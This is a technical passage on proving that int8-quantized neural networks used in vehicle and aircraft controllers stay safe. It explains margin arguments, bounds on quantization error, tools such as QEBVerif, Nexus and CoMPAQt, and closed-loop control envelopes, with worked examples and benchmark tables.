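The case for the idealized model is practical rather than theoretical. It depends on the tools that exist for that model and on how easily engineers can use the result. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that with linear requirements, verifying a quantized network stays in NP, the same complexity class as for exact arithmetic. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying integer networks can be harder than verifying real-valued ones, but their proof uses neurons with exponentially long numbers and requirements that combine the individual bits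 of those numbers. Neither applies to an int8 network that must keep a score above 0.

### The margin argument

Let f(x) be the idealized model's score and g(x) the integer model's score, decoded into a real number. The requirement is a score above 0 throughout an input region X. Suppose that for every x in X

f(x) ≥ m

|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ e

If m > e, the integer model meets the requirement. The proof is short. At any x in X, g(x) is below f(x) by at most e, so

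g(x) ≥ f(x) − e ≥ m − e > 0

The argument does not depend on the network's depth or the rounding rule, because the integer arithmetic affects it only through e. The engineers also don't need to know m exactly. They can use the verifier to prove f(x) > e instead of f(x) > 0, which is the same kind of problem with a different threshold. Tools such as QEBVerif compute e, and *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) reports tighter bounds than QEBVerif's symbolic analysis for small input regions.

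A classifier needs a margin of more than twice the error bound. Suppose the right class leads every other class by at least d throughout the region in the idealized model, and each output of the integer model may differ by up to e. The right class can lose e while another class gains e, so its lead in the integer model is at least d − 2e. If d > 2e, the class stays the same. For example, if the idealized outputs are 2.0 and 1.9 and e = 0.04, the integer outputs are at worst 1.96 and 1.94. If e = 0.06, the integer model might compute 1.94 and 1.96 and pick the wrong class.

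The factor of 2 is often pessimistic. Both outputs come from the same hidden layers, so a rounding error there may shift them in the same direction. An analysis can instead directly bound the deviation of their difference, which is never more than 2e and may be much less.

A safety argument needs a bound on how much quantization changes every output. For classifiers, Zhang and colleagues define QEBVerif's task as bounding only the change in the predicted class's output. Under that definition, another class's score could still change enough to overtake the predicted one. The same paper also gives a more general definition that bounds the change in every output.

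The margin argument gives a formal guarantee for the quantized network because it combines a proof about the idealized model with the error bound e. Henzinger and colleagues' claim that no formal guarantee carries over to the quantized network applies to a proof about the idealized model alone.

Giacobbe and colleagues found seven images on which the idealized model was robust but the 8-bit network could be attacked. For each image, the deviation at the attacked input must be at least as large as the idealized model's lead there. Any sound bound would therefore have been at least as large as the margin, and the method could not have decided the image. In Sena and colleagues' example, the required output is 2.7 and the exact output is 2.745, which leaves a margin of 0.045. The version with six fractional bits deviates by 0.058, so no correct bound could have produced a proof.

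### Signed and symmetric bounds

The brake score, 0.7·x1 − 0.4·x2 with x1 in [0.50, 1.00] and x2 in [0, 0.75], has a margin of 0.05. With weights in quarters, 0.75 and −0.5, the deviation is

0.05·x1 − 0.1·x2

It is largest at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where it equals 0.05, and smallest at x1 = 0.50 and x2 = 0.75, where it equals −0.05. So e is 0.05, which is not smaller than the margin. The argument therefore does not prove that the quarter-weight version meets the requirement, which is correct, because that version violates it.

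With weights in eighths, the deviation is 0.05·x1 + 0.025·x2, which lies between 0.025 and 0.06875, so e is 0.06875. The argument again proves nothing, but this time the integer model is safe, and its lowest score, 0.09375, is higher than the idealized model's. The bound e is symmetric, meaning that it limits the size of the deviation and ignores its sign. Here every deviation is positive, so rounding the weights only raises the score.

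A *signed* bound keeps this information by giving separate lower and upper limits. Only the lower limit matters for a score that must stay above 0. The deviation is at least 0.025, so the score is at least 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075.

| Weights rounded to multiples of | Deviation | Lowest score guaranteed by e | Lowest score guaranteed by the signed bound | Actual lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | −0.05 to 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
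| 1/8 | 0.025 to 0.06875 | −0.01875 | 0.075 | 0.09375 |
| 1/16 | −0.0125 to 0.0125 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | 0.0625 |
| 1/32 | −0.0172 to −0.0063 | 0.0328 | 0.0328 | 0.0391 |

Signed bounds require little extra computation, since QEBVerif's first stage already computes an interval for the deviation. They also weaken the objection that this approach must fail whenever the idealized model violates the requirement. If the engineers require a score above 0.07, the idealized model fails with 0.05, but the signed bound still proves that the version in eighths meets the requirement, which a symmetric bound could never do.

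Even the signed bound gives only 0.075 for the version in eighths, whose true minimum is 0.09375, because it combines the lowest score with the lowest deviation, and these occur at different inputs. Splitting the region reduces this loss and can make the symmetric bound sufficient. For x1 up to 0.6, the deviation is at most 0.04875, just under the margin of 0.05. For x1 above 0.6, the score is at least 0.12 and the deviation is at most 0.06875. Two easy proofs therefore cover the whole region, although one proof with a single e does not.

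For the int8 layer, the bound is almost exact. Rounding −0.4 to −0.4024 lowers the score by at most 0.0018, and the final rounding to steps of 1/256 changes it by at most 0.0020. So e is about 0.0037, and the int8 score is at least 0.0463. Because this score is a multiple of 1/256, it is at least 12/256, the minimum brute force found.

These figures apply to inputs that the int8 encoding represents exactly. The encoding rounds any other sensor reading by at most 1/256 per input, which changes the idealized score by up to (0.7 + 0.4)/256, or 0.0043. This raises the deviation to about 0.008, still far below 0.05. Rounding cannot push a reading out of the region, because the region's edges are themselves encoded values. The proof now covers every real-valued reading in the region, not only the 6,305 pairs of integers.

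### Choosing the idealized model

The idealized model f has two natural choices. It can be the network as the engineers trained it, here with weights 0.7 and −0.4, or it can use the converter's rounded weights, 0.7 and −0.4024, in exact arithmetic. The bounds differ because weight rounding counts towards e only when f is the trained network.

*QEBVerif*, by Zhang and colleagues, gives a small example with 4-bit numbers. The largest deviation from the trained network is 0.067 when both weights and activations are quantized, and 0.04422 when only the weights are. Quantizing the activations must add at least the difference at some input, so e is at least 0.023 when measured against the network with quantized weights. It could still be much smaller than 0.067.

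A smaller e does not by itself make a proof easier, because the margin changes as well. With the rounded int8 weights, the brake layer's margin falls from 0.05 to 0.0482 and e falls from 0.0037 to 0.0020. The guaranteed score is 0.0463 either way, because the lowest score and the worst weight error occur at the same corner. The version in eighths does benefit from using rounded weights, which give it a margin of 0.09375. Everything else in that version is exact, so no deviation remains and the proof succeeds without a signed bound. In general, using the rounded weights lets the verifier account for weight errors exactly instead of assuming the worst case.

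Using the rounded weights as f means repeating the hard search for each version, because each needs its own proof. With the trained network as f, a single proof that the score is at least 0.05 covers the versions in sixteenths and thirty-seconds as well as the int8 layer, each with its own e. It therefore makes sense to try the trained network first and switch to the rounded weights only where weight rounding uses up the margin.

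The two models must receive the same input, but it is easy to introduce a small scaling mismatch. In the QEBVerif example, inputs are integers from 0 to 15. The trained network reads the integer 9 as 9/15 = 0.6, but the quantized network's scaling treats it as 9/16 = 0.5625. The definition of quantization error includes this mismatch, so the bound is still correct but larger than rounding alone would make it. With 8-bit inputs, the two values differ by a factor of 255/256, or about 0.4%.

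### The error as a disturbance on the vehicle

The requirement on a car is usually about its motion, such as keeping a safe gap, and the network is only one part of the function that controls this motion. An error bound like e is easy to use in an analysis of the whole function. Suppose a network commands acceleration and its integer version can be off by up to 0.1 m/s². Over 5 seconds, the speed can then be off by up to 0.1·5 = 0.5 m/s and the position by up to ½·0.1·5² = 1.25 m. An engineer could add 1.25 m to the required gap.

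That simple calculation is limited because the position error grows with the square of the time, reaching 5 m after 10 seconds, and because it leaves out feedback. The network receives new measurements of gap and speed at every control step and may correct for earlier errors. Closed-loop analysis includes this feedback by tracking the network and the vehicle together.

*Towards Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Harikishan, Ghosh and Lohar, 2024) presents Nexus, a tool that takes this approach in two stages. The first stage is reachability analysis, which computes a set that contains every state the system could reach from given starting states. At each control step, Nexus widens the network's output by a chosen error e before it computes the next states. If no unsafe state is reachable, any implementation whose output stays within e of the network's is safe for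 the period analysed. In the second stage, Nexus generates fixed-point code whose error it can prove to be at most e, using the input ranges from the first stage.

One of their examples is a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, with an error of 10^(−5) and a control step every 0.05 seconds. Nexus proved that the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pendulum all stay between −0.2 and 0.2 for one second. The benchmarks also included adaptive cruise controllers, which keep a car at a safe distance from the one ahead:

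| Hidden layers | Parameters | Error 10^(−3): safe? | Code found? | Error 10^(−5): safe? | Code found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 980 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | 1,820 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 7 | 2,660 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 10 | 3,920 | analysis failed | – | analysis failed | – |

For the controller with five hidden layers, Nexus found code that met the error bound of 10^(−5) but found none for the looser bound of 10^(−3), even though the same code meets both. This happened because the settings started the search at 32 fractional bits for the stricter bound and at 20 for the looser one. The result for the controller with seven layers is more informative. Its closed loop was provably safe with either error, but Nexus could not prove that any code with at most 32 bits per number met the bound, because Nexus's error estimates grow with every layer. The safety argument needs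 both proofs, so it was incomplete for this controller.

The size of e can also determine the closed-loop result. In a benchmark about driving a car up a hill, the system was safe with an error of 10^(−5), but Nexus reported it unsafe with an error of 10^(−3).

Nexus's guarantees cover only the simulated period. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, prove safety for unlimited time. They start from a *control envelope*, a rule that lists which actions a controller may take in each state, with a proof that following the rule keeps the system safe however long it runs. They then check that the network's action is still permitted after an adversary adds an error of up to δ to its output.

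Their introductory example shows why the vehicle model needs attention too. A robot at distance p from a wall drives towards it and sets its speed v at least once every T seconds. It may only move forward, at any speed with T·v ≤ p. This rule is provably safe in exact arithmetic, but it tolerates no error. If the robot has stopped at the wall, any forward error in v causes a collision. Braking earlier does not solve this, because small errors could still add up until the robot reaches the wall.

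The remedy is to let the robot reverse. With T = 1, Teuber and colleagues use the control formula

v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10)

At the wall, this commands a speed of −0.5. They proved that the robot stays safe when both the measured distance and the speed may be off by 0.25. In the worst case at the wall, the robot measures p = 0.25, commands about −0.256, and still moves backwards, at −0.006. This tolerance allows faster code. A 32-bit version of the formula took 68 processor cycles and had an error of at most 0.0000054, which is far more accurate than the proof required. A version with at most 17 bits per number took 30 cycles and still met the limit of 0.25.

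An existing cruise control proof had the same weakness. Its envelope allowed the car to get so close to the car in front that only braking at exactly full strength would avoid a crash. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope and proved that it tolerates errors, then verified a network with 256 ReLU neurons and over 12,000 parameters. Allowing an error of 1.0 in the commanded acceleration raised the verification time from 2 to 9.3 minutes. A bit-exact proof of the network alone would not have revealed the flaw in the envelope.

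A second cruise controller chooses among full braking, no change and full acceleration by taking the largest of three outputs. The rule d > 2e cannot hold for every input, because at some inputs the two largest outputs are equal, so the lead d is 0 and even the smallest error can change the choice. But a changed choice is dangerous only if the new action is unsafe at that point. Teuber and colleagues therefore proved that every action the controller could select with errors of up to 0.01 on the outputs is safe. Verification took one minute, compared with 59 seconds without errors.

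These proofs do not yet cover int8 controllers. The code for the two cruise controllers used 29 to 32 bits per number, even where the tolerance was as large as 1.0. Pessimistic error analysis is probably more responsible for this than a real need for such precision. Still, the second controller's tolerance of 0.01 would be hard to meet with int8, because rounding to the nearest step stays within 0.01 only if the steps are at most 0.02, and 256 values with that spacing cover a range of only 5.1.

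A related check applies to equilibrium networks, which compute their output by solving an equation instead of passing data through a stack of layers. Researchers have used similar networks as controllers because some designs guarantee a stable system. In *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026) compute a margin from the weights alone. If quantization changes the weight matrix by less than this margin, the equation still has exactly one solution for every input, and the solver still finds it. They tested this on MNIST rather than on a vehicle. As expected from the margin, the network failed to converge with weights of 3 or 4 bits and converged with 5 or more. At 8 bits, the margin was 0.227 and the change in the weights was only 0.035, yet the proven limit on the solution's shift was 18%, far more than the shift they measured. A bound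 can thus be too large to be useful for steering a car even when quantization barely changes the network's behaviour.

### Bit-exact proofs with a continuous vehicle

Closed-loop safety is harder to prove by verifying the integer network directly, because the vehicle moves according to differential equations over real numbers, while a bit-vector solver works only with integers. Teuber and colleagues note that existing bit-vector tools cannot handle the real-valued polynomial constraints their method needs.

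One option is to model the vehicle in finite precision as well. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) does this for classical controllers without neural networks. It models the controller's arithmetic bit by bit, but then has to account for the errors that finite precision introduces into the model of the physical system. With this option, verifying the integer network directly also requires an error bound, for the physics instead of the network.

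Engineers could also use a bit-exact proof as a contract. For example, a solver might prove that the integer network always commands a deceleration of at least 3 m/s² when the gap is below 20 m and the closing speed is above 5 m/s. An analysis of the vehicle can then use this fact without any other information about the network. The margin doesn't have to cover e, but the contract gives only a minimum deceleration, whereas f(x) ± e tracks the command as the gap closes.

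For networks with few inputs, a simpler method is to run the network on every possible input. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) proposes rounding the inputs to a grid before they enter the network, which leaves a finite list of cases to try. Jia and Rinard developed the method for aircraft collision avoidance, where simulations had shown that the rounding leaves acceptable accuracy. An int8 network already rounds its inputs to a grid. If engineers run the cases on the target implementation, they don't need a model of the arithmetic, so the results contain no error from one.

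*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) extends this idea to the closed loop. Each combination of rounded inputs stands for a small cell of real states in which the network always gives the same command. The method computes how the aircraft can move from each cell under that command. It only needs to run the network, so the network's size and layer types do not matter. When the check fails, the method refines the grid until it finds a case in which the original network, without rounding, also fails. It found such failures in the early prototype. The study rounded only the inputs and did not use int8 arithmetic in the network, but the method would work equally well with an int8 network.

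Exhaustive testing is practical only for networks with few inputs. At a million runs per second, trying every combination of three int8 inputs takes 17 seconds. Five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, take about 13 days, and six take nine years. Exhaustive testing can therefore cover a small cruise controller that receives a gap and two speeds, but not a network that receives a camera image.

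## How the deviation between the two models is bounded

The margin argument requires a number e that the deviation between the two models never exceeds in the input region. Tests cannot establish e, because the deviation may be larger on an untested input. A method for computing e therefore has to account for all inputs in the region at once, for both networks. How tight the bound is depends mostly on how well the method uses the fact that both networks receive the same input.

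### Subtracting two output ranges

The simplest method does not use that fact. It computes the range of each network's output separately and subtracts the idealized range from the int8 range. In the brake region, the idealized score runs from 0.05 to 0.70 and the int8 score from 0.0469 to 0.6992. The deviation must therefore lie between −0.653, the lowest int8 score minus the highest idealized score, and 0.649, the highest int8 score minus the lowest idealized score.

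This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because the actual deviation is at most 0.0037, about 175 times smaller. The subtraction compares the int8 score at one corner of the region with the idealized score at the opposite corner, and no single input is at both. Subtracting the idealized network's scores from each other in this way would also give a "deviation" of up to 0.65.

Using more bits doesn't narrow the interval either, since its width mostly reflects how much the outputs vary over the region. Zhang and colleagues used subtraction as the baseline in their QEBVerif experiments. For an MNIST classifier with one hidden layer, its intervals had an average width of 7.02 with 4-bit numbers and 7.96 with 10-bit numbers.

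For the margin argument, subtraction is in fact a detour. Suppose the separate analyses show that the integer score is at least g_min and the idealized score is at most f_max, and that a verifier has proved a margin m. The argument then guarantees an integer score of at least

m + g_min − f_max

Since m is at most f_max, this bound is never better than g_min, which the analysis of the integer network already established. In the brake example, g_min is 0.0469, so the requirement can be proved without the idealized model. A deviation bound is useful in a proof only if it comes from analysing the two networks together.

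### Following the difference through the layers

Paulsen and colleagues did this in 2020 with a tool called ReluDiff, the starting point for QEBVerif. The two networks have the same layout, so every neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. ReluDiff computes an interval for the difference between each pair, layer by layer. Let w be a weight and x a value in the idealized model, and let w' and x' be their quantized counterparts. Then

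w'·x' − w·x = w'·(x' − x) + (w' − w)·x

The first term passes on the difference from the previous layer, and the second adds the error in this weight. Neither term contains the full output of a network, so large parts common to both networks cancel before they can loosen the bound.

In the int8 brake layer, both models receive the same inputs, so the first term is 0. Adding the final rounding to the second term gives the same limit of 0.0037 as before, without a solver.

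ReLUs make the difference harder to bound. Over the input region, a neuron's sum may be always positive (on), always negative (off), or able to switch, so a pair of matching neurons in the two networks has nine possible combinations. The difference passes through unchanged if both neurons are always on and becomes 0 if both are always off. If either can switch, the tool needs a rule that covers every case, and such rules usually lose some precision. When the final interval is too wide, ReluDiff splits the input region and analyses the parts separately. A later version, NeuroDiff, tightened the rules.

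These tools can bound the effect of quantizing the weights, but they have no rule for activations that the chip rounds and clamps. Zhang and colleagues show with a small network why that matters:

h1 = ReLU(1.2·x1 − 0.2·x2)

h2 = ReLU(−0.7·x1 + 0.8·x2)

y = 0.3·h1 + 0.7·h2

The quantized model rounds the weights, h1 and h2 to multiples of 0.25. Its weights are 1.25, −0.25, −0.75 and 0.75 in the hidden layer and 0.25 and 0.75 in the output layer. The inputs are integers from 0 to 15, which the idealized model divides by 15 and the quantized model by 16. The region contains nine inputs, with the first integer from 8 to 10 and the second from 5 to 7.

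The idealized model represents the input (9, 6) as 0.6 and 0.4, so h1 is 0.64, h2 is 0 and y is 0.192. In the quantized model, the first sum is 0.609, which rounds to 0.5, and the second is negative, so the output is 0.25·0.5 = 0.125. The deviation is 0.067, which Zhang and colleagues give as the maximum over the region. If only the weights are quantized, the maximum is 0.04422, at the input (10, 5). An analysis of the weights alone would therefore give a bound that the fully quantized network exceeds.

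The figure of 0.067 also depends on the rounding rule. At (9, 5) the first sum is exactly 0.625, halfway between 0.5 and 0.75. Rounding it up to 0.75 gives a deviation of 0.0085. Rounding ties to the even integer, as Python's built-in function does, gives 0.5 and a deviation of 0.071. QEBVerif defines rounding only as going to the nearest integer, but its example relies on rounding ties up.

### QEBVerif: rounding and clamping included

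QEBVerif extends the layer-by-layer method to activations. Rounding to the nearest step changes a value by at most half a step, so the tool widens each hidden neuron's difference interval by that amount, here 0.125 on each side.

Clamping requires more cases. The range of a quantized neuron's sum can lie entirely below 0, entirely above the upper limit, or entirely between the two. It can also cross 0, the upper limit, or both. Combining these six cases with the three for the idealized ReLU gives 18 patterns, which QEBVerif covers with 11 rules because some patterns share a rule.

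Zhang and colleagues work through the small network for a larger region, with the first integer from 6 to 12 and the second from 3 to 9. For the second hidden neuron, the difference before activation lies between −0.204 and 0.123. In this region the idealized neuron never outputs more than 0.2 and the quantized neuron never outputs less than 0, so the difference after activation cannot be below −0.2. The rule for this pattern uses this bound. At the output, QEBVerif computes the interval in the second row below. The region has only 49 inputs, so running them all gives the true interval.

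| Method | Deviation lies between | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the output ranges | −0.264 and 0.330 | 0.594 |
| QEBVerif, interval variant | −0.245 and 0.118 | 0.362 |
| Running all 49 inputs | −0.152 and 0.002 | 0.154 |

The interval is much tighter than the one subtraction gives, but still more than twice as wide as necessary, in a network with two hidden neurons. Its calculation treats the two rounding errors as if both could be at their worst for the same input, and does not account for h1 and h2 depending on the same x1 and x2.

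The *symbolic* variant of QEBVerif keeps track of this dependence. For each neuron in both networks, it stores a lower and an upper bound as linear expressions in the network's inputs. It subtracts these expressions and only then inserts the input ranges. For the brake score with weights in eighths, the subtraction gives the exact deviation, 0.05·x1 + 0.025·x2. In a deep network the expressions are only approximate, because wherever a clamp may or may not act, the tool replaces a bent function with straight lines above and below it.

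To measure the gain, Zhang and colleagues tested 8-bit versions of MNIST classifiers on 30 images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 3 grey levels. For each image they checked whether the deviation of the predicted class's score stays below each of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8, giving 150 tasks per network. Each cell gives the average width of the interval and the number of tasks proved.

| Hidden layers | Subtraction | Interval variant | Symbolic variant |
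|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 neurons | 7.95 (64) | 0.89 (135) | 1.02 (136) |
| 2 × 100 | 24.58 (0) | 5.99 (66) | 2.14 (108) |
| 3 × 100 | 55.42 (0) | 40.84 (0) | 3.48 (86) |
| 2 × 512 | 32.43 (1) | 8.99 (50) | 2.39 (128) |
| 4 × 1024 | 226.1 (0) | 226.1 (0) | 6.20 (27) |

The interval variant works well for networks with one hidden layer but is nearly useless for those with three. The symbolic variant degrades far more slowly as layers are added. Nobody knows the true deviation of these networks, so some of the unproved tasks may be false, and the counts may understate the tool's success rate on the true ones.

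On the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the size of the input region determines the outcome. One input step is 1/256. For each radius, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the deviation around five input points stays below 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which makes 25 tasks. The figures are for the first network at 8 bits.

| Radius in input steps | Width by subtraction | Width, symbolic variant | Proved by symbolic variant |
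|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.57 | 0.01 | 24 of 25 |
| 6 | 5.00 | 0.16 | 18 of 25 |
| 13 | 7.90 | 5.84 | 8 of 25 |
| 19 | 54.27 | 58.73 | 5 of 25 |
| 26 | 190.0 | 209.6 | 5 of 25 |

At radius 3, the symbolic variant is more than 300 times tighter than subtraction, but by radius 19 it is slightly worse, because the approximations around each clamp and ReLU grow with the region until they outweigh the benefit of tracking what the two networks have in common. The symbolic variant also does badly with very coarse numbers. At 4 bits and radius 3, its average width was 145.7, against 0.70 for subtraction. Since all three variants are sound, an engineer can run them all and intersect their intervals.

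If the interval still exceeds the required e, QEBVerif turns to an exact method. It writes both networks as one mixed-integer linear program and adds the constraint that the deviation d has a size of at least e. The size of a number is not linear, so the program introduces a variable η for the larger of d and 0 and uses the identity

|d| = 2η − d

With d = −0.067, for example, η is 0 and the right-hand side is 0.067. If the program has no solution, the deviation is always below e. Otherwise the solution is an input at which the two networks differ by at least e. QEBVerif also adds the intervals from the first stage to the program as constraints, which helps on hard tasks. This stage makes QEBVerif complete, at least in exact arithmetic, but the solver has to search two networks at once, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially.

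### Zonotopes and the joint rule for rounding and clamping

Debbas and colleagues replace QEBVerif's linear bounds with zonotopes. A zonotope describes a set of values by a centre and a number of noise symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1:

z = v + M·ε

Here v is the centre, ε is the list of noise symbols, and the matrix M records how strongly each symbol affects each value. The inputs of the brake region are x1 = 0.75 + 0.25·ε1 and x2 = 0.375 + 0.375·ε2. The idealized score is then

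0.375 + 0.175·ε1 − 0.15·ε2

Its lowest value is 0.05, reached when ε1 is −1 and ε2 is 1. Multiplying by weights and summing loses no precision, because a linear function of a zonotope is another zonotope. Only the nonlinear steps require approximation, and each adds a noise symbol for the error it introduces.

In an integer network, the nonlinear step is rounding followed by clamping. One could approximate each separately, but that adds two symbols per neuron and gives a looser result. Debbas and colleagues derive one rule for the combination. Let x be the neuron's sum in units of output steps, known to lie between l and u, and let C be the largest output, which is 255 for an unsigned 8-bit number. The rule finds a slope λ, an offset μ and an error ê such that the output y always satisfies

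λ·x + μ − ê ≤ y ≤ λ·x + μ + ê

Graphically, this is the narrowest slanted strip that contains the whole staircase. The parameters depend on where l and u lie.

If x stays within the clamping limits, only rounding changes it, so the slope is 1, the offset 0 and the error 0.5. If every x rounds to the same integer, the output is that integer and the error is 0. The output is always 0 if x stays below −0.5, and always C if x stays above C + 0.5.

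If x can fall below −0.5 but never reaches the upper limit, let r be the largest output, which is u rounded to an integer. Then

λ = r/(r − l − 0.5)

The upper edge of the strip is λ·x − λ·l and the lower edge is λ·x − λ/2. The offset μ is the average of −λ·l and −λ/2, and ê is half their difference. For example, if l = −2.5 and u = 6, then λ = 6/8 = 0.75, the upper edge is 0.75·x + 1.875 and the lower edge is 0.75·x − 0.375. This gives μ = 0.75 and ê = 1.125, so y lies within 1.125 of 0.75·x + 0.75. The upper edge touches the staircase at x = −2.5, where the output is 0, and at x = 5.5, where the output jumps to 6. The lower edge touches it at x = 0.5, just before the first step up. A neuron that can reach the upper limit but not the lower one has a mirror-image rule.

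If x can cross both limits, the strip must cover a flat part, a staircase and another flat part. The slope is C/(u − 0.5) if C − l ≤ u, and C/(C − l − 0.5) otherwise. With 4-bit outputs (C = 15), l = −2.5 and u = 25.5, the slope is 0.6 and the error is 3.3 steps, over six times that of a neuron that only rounds.

The strip includes some impossible outputs, such as negative ones. The *constrained* zonotope excludes these with inequalities like y ≥ 0 and y ≤ r. Finding the lowest output then requires solving a linear program, whereas a plain zonotope needs only a sum. Debbas and colleagues tried using more than two inequalities per neuron, but this tightened the bounds by less than 0.6%, so they kept two.

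They compared their method with the symbolic variant of QEBVerif on ten ACAS Xu networks, each with 6-, 8- and 10-bit numbers, around one input point. The table shows average widths over all networks, bit widths and outputs.

| Radius in input steps | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
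| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

At radii 3 and 6, the constrained zonotopes gave intervals about 70 to 85% narrower than QEBVerif's and took 65 to 80% less time. From radius 13 on, QEBVerif's intervals were narrower. The plain zonotopes took about 2 milliseconds, and QEBVerif took nearly 300 times as long.

The improvement for int8 is smaller than these averages suggest, because most of the overall improvement comes from the 6-bit networks. For those, the average width at radius 6 was 5.1 with constrained zonotopes and 34.3 with QEBVerif. With 8 bits the widths were 5.1 and 7.6, a reduction of one third, and with 10 bits QEBVerif's average was smaller, at 2.8 compared with 3.7.

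Even the tightest average interval here, at radius 3, is too wide to use. An interval of width 1.4 allows a deviation of at least 0.7 in one direction, and one of width 5.1 allows at least 2.55, whereas the tolerances that Zhang and colleagues set for ACAS Xu were 0.05 to 0.4. At larger radii, all the methods return bounds too wide for any margin to cover.

QEBVerif's own results look far better, with an average width of 0.16 instead of 7.6 at radius 6 and 8 bits. The input point alone does not explain this, because Debbas and colleagues took their point from the same five that QEBVerif averaged over, and an average of 0.16 means that none of the five had a width above 0.8. The difference must come from the other networks, from the outputs other than the predicted class, which Zhang and colleagues left out, or from how each group ran the tool. The bound for the predicted class of one network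 is evidently a poor guide to the bounds for other outputs and networks.

There is also a structural reason for the wide intervals. Debbas and colleagues analyse the two networks independently, with separate noise symbols even for the inputs, and then take the difference. The inequalities do not link the networks either. The result is therefore exactly the subtraction of two output ranges, although each range is much tighter than interval analysis would make it. For the brake score with weights in eighths, the quantized score is

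0.421875 + 0.1875·ε1 − 0.140625·ε2

If the integer model's score uses the same ε1 and ε2 as the idealized score, the difference is 0.046875 + 0.0125·ε1 + 0.009375·ε2, which gives the true range of 0.025 to 0.06875. With separate symbols, nothing cancels and the range becomes −0.606 to 0.700. This lack of cancellation probably explains why the zonotope widths at radius 19 varied by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits.

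Debbas and colleagues tried sharing the input symbols. The average width hardly changed (361.18 against 361.11), and at small radii the result was slightly worse. Sharing only the inputs is probably not enough in a network with six hidden layers, where every ReLU and rounding step adds a symbol that belongs to only one of the two networks. They mention earlier work with differential zonotopes, which track the relationship between two networks directly. Combining those with the joint rule for rounding and clamping looks like the natural next step.

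Until then, the joint rule seems more useful for bounding the integer network itself. The rule computes a sound lower bound on the integer score in milliseconds, and going through the deviation would only weaken that bound because of the detour described above.

### Choosing the number format to fit an error budget

The methods so far take a quantized network as given and compute e. An engineer who already knows the margin can instead look for the coarsest number format that keeps e within that margin. Nexus does this when it generates code for a given error.

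For the brake score the budget is 0.05. Suppose the weights and the score are multiples of 2^(−F). Each weight is then off by at most half a step, and so is the final score. Since x1 is at most 1 and x2 at most 0.75, the error satisfies

e ≤ (1 + 0.75 + 1)·2^(−F)/2 = 1.375·2^(−F)

With four fractional bits this bound is 0.086, which exceeds the budget, and with five it is 0.043. A tool that assumes the worst-case rounding error for every weight therefore chooses five bits. But the actual weights, 0.7 and 0.4, are fairly close to multiples of 1/16. Rounding them changes the score by at most 0.0125, and the final rounding changes it by at most 0.03125, for a total of 0.04375, so four bits are enough. In a network with many layers, such overestimates multiply, which may be one reason the controllers in the Nexus benchmarks needed so many bits.

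In *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025) cite quantization schemes with error bounds by Lohar and colleagues (2023) and Ben Khalifa and Martel (2024), but object that each guarantee is tied to its own scheme. This is a serious limitation for a car whose chip and converter are already fixed. If the hardware offers only int8, engineers cannot choose the number of bits. They could still use the error budget to decide which layers need 16-bit activations, on chips that support them, or where to choose a narrower range and thus a smaller step.

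### Correcting the output at run time

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen instead let the quantized network sometimes choose a different class from the original one. Their system, CoMPAQt, detects at run time when this could happen and then uses a more precise network.

The detection relies on the quantized network's lead, the difference between its highest and second-highest class scores. For each class c, CoMPAQt computes in advance d_c, the largest lead with which the quantized network can choose c, anywhere in the input space, while the original network chooses another class. If the quantized network chooses c at run time with a lead above d_c, the two networks must agree. This is the margin argument in reverse, with the margin measured on the quantized output for each input. If no output deviates by more than e, then d_c is at most 2e, but it may be much smaller.

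The system keeps several versions of the network, for example with 8, 12 and 16 bits. Suppose the limits for a class are 10, 5 and 1. If the 8-bit network chooses this class with a lead of 2, the lead is below both the 8-bit and 12-bit limits, so the system skips to the 16-bit network. If the lead there is above 1, the system returns the answer. Otherwise, it runs the original floating-point network. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen prove that, for every input whose values lie between 0 and 1, the result is the class that the original network assigns.

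CoMPAQt computes d_c by putting both networks into one integer program, as QEBVerif does, but with approximations. An exact encoding of an 8-bit neuron would need ten 0-or-1 variables. CoMPAQt allows any value within half a step of the unrounded one, which leaves at most two. It also adds constraints that limit the difference between each neuron and its counterpart in the other network. On one network with 8 bits, the exact encoding without these constraints reached an average bound of 3.38 within the allowed 1.5 hours. Adding the constraints reduced this to 1.36, and adding the approximations as well reduced it to 1.14. For the 16-bit version, the constraints alone cut the bound from 5.54 to 0.23. If time runs out, the solver still returns a valid upper bound, so the guarantee still holds and only the number of unnecessary corrections increases.

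Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure computation by the number of bits multiplied in each product, which is 64 for int8 and 576 for 32-bit floating point. The *effective bits* are the square root of the average total. The table gives results for networks trained on MNIST and two tabular datasets, Adult (incomes) and Credit (loan defaults).

| Network | int8 agrees with the original on test inputs | Agreement guaranteed by int8 alone | Effective bits, starting at 8 | Effective bits, starting at 12 |
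|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 2 × 50 neurons | 98.7% | 64.1% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Credit, 2 × 50 | 99.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 12.1 |
| MNIST, 2 × 50 | 98.7% | 14.0% | 14.6 | 13.3 |
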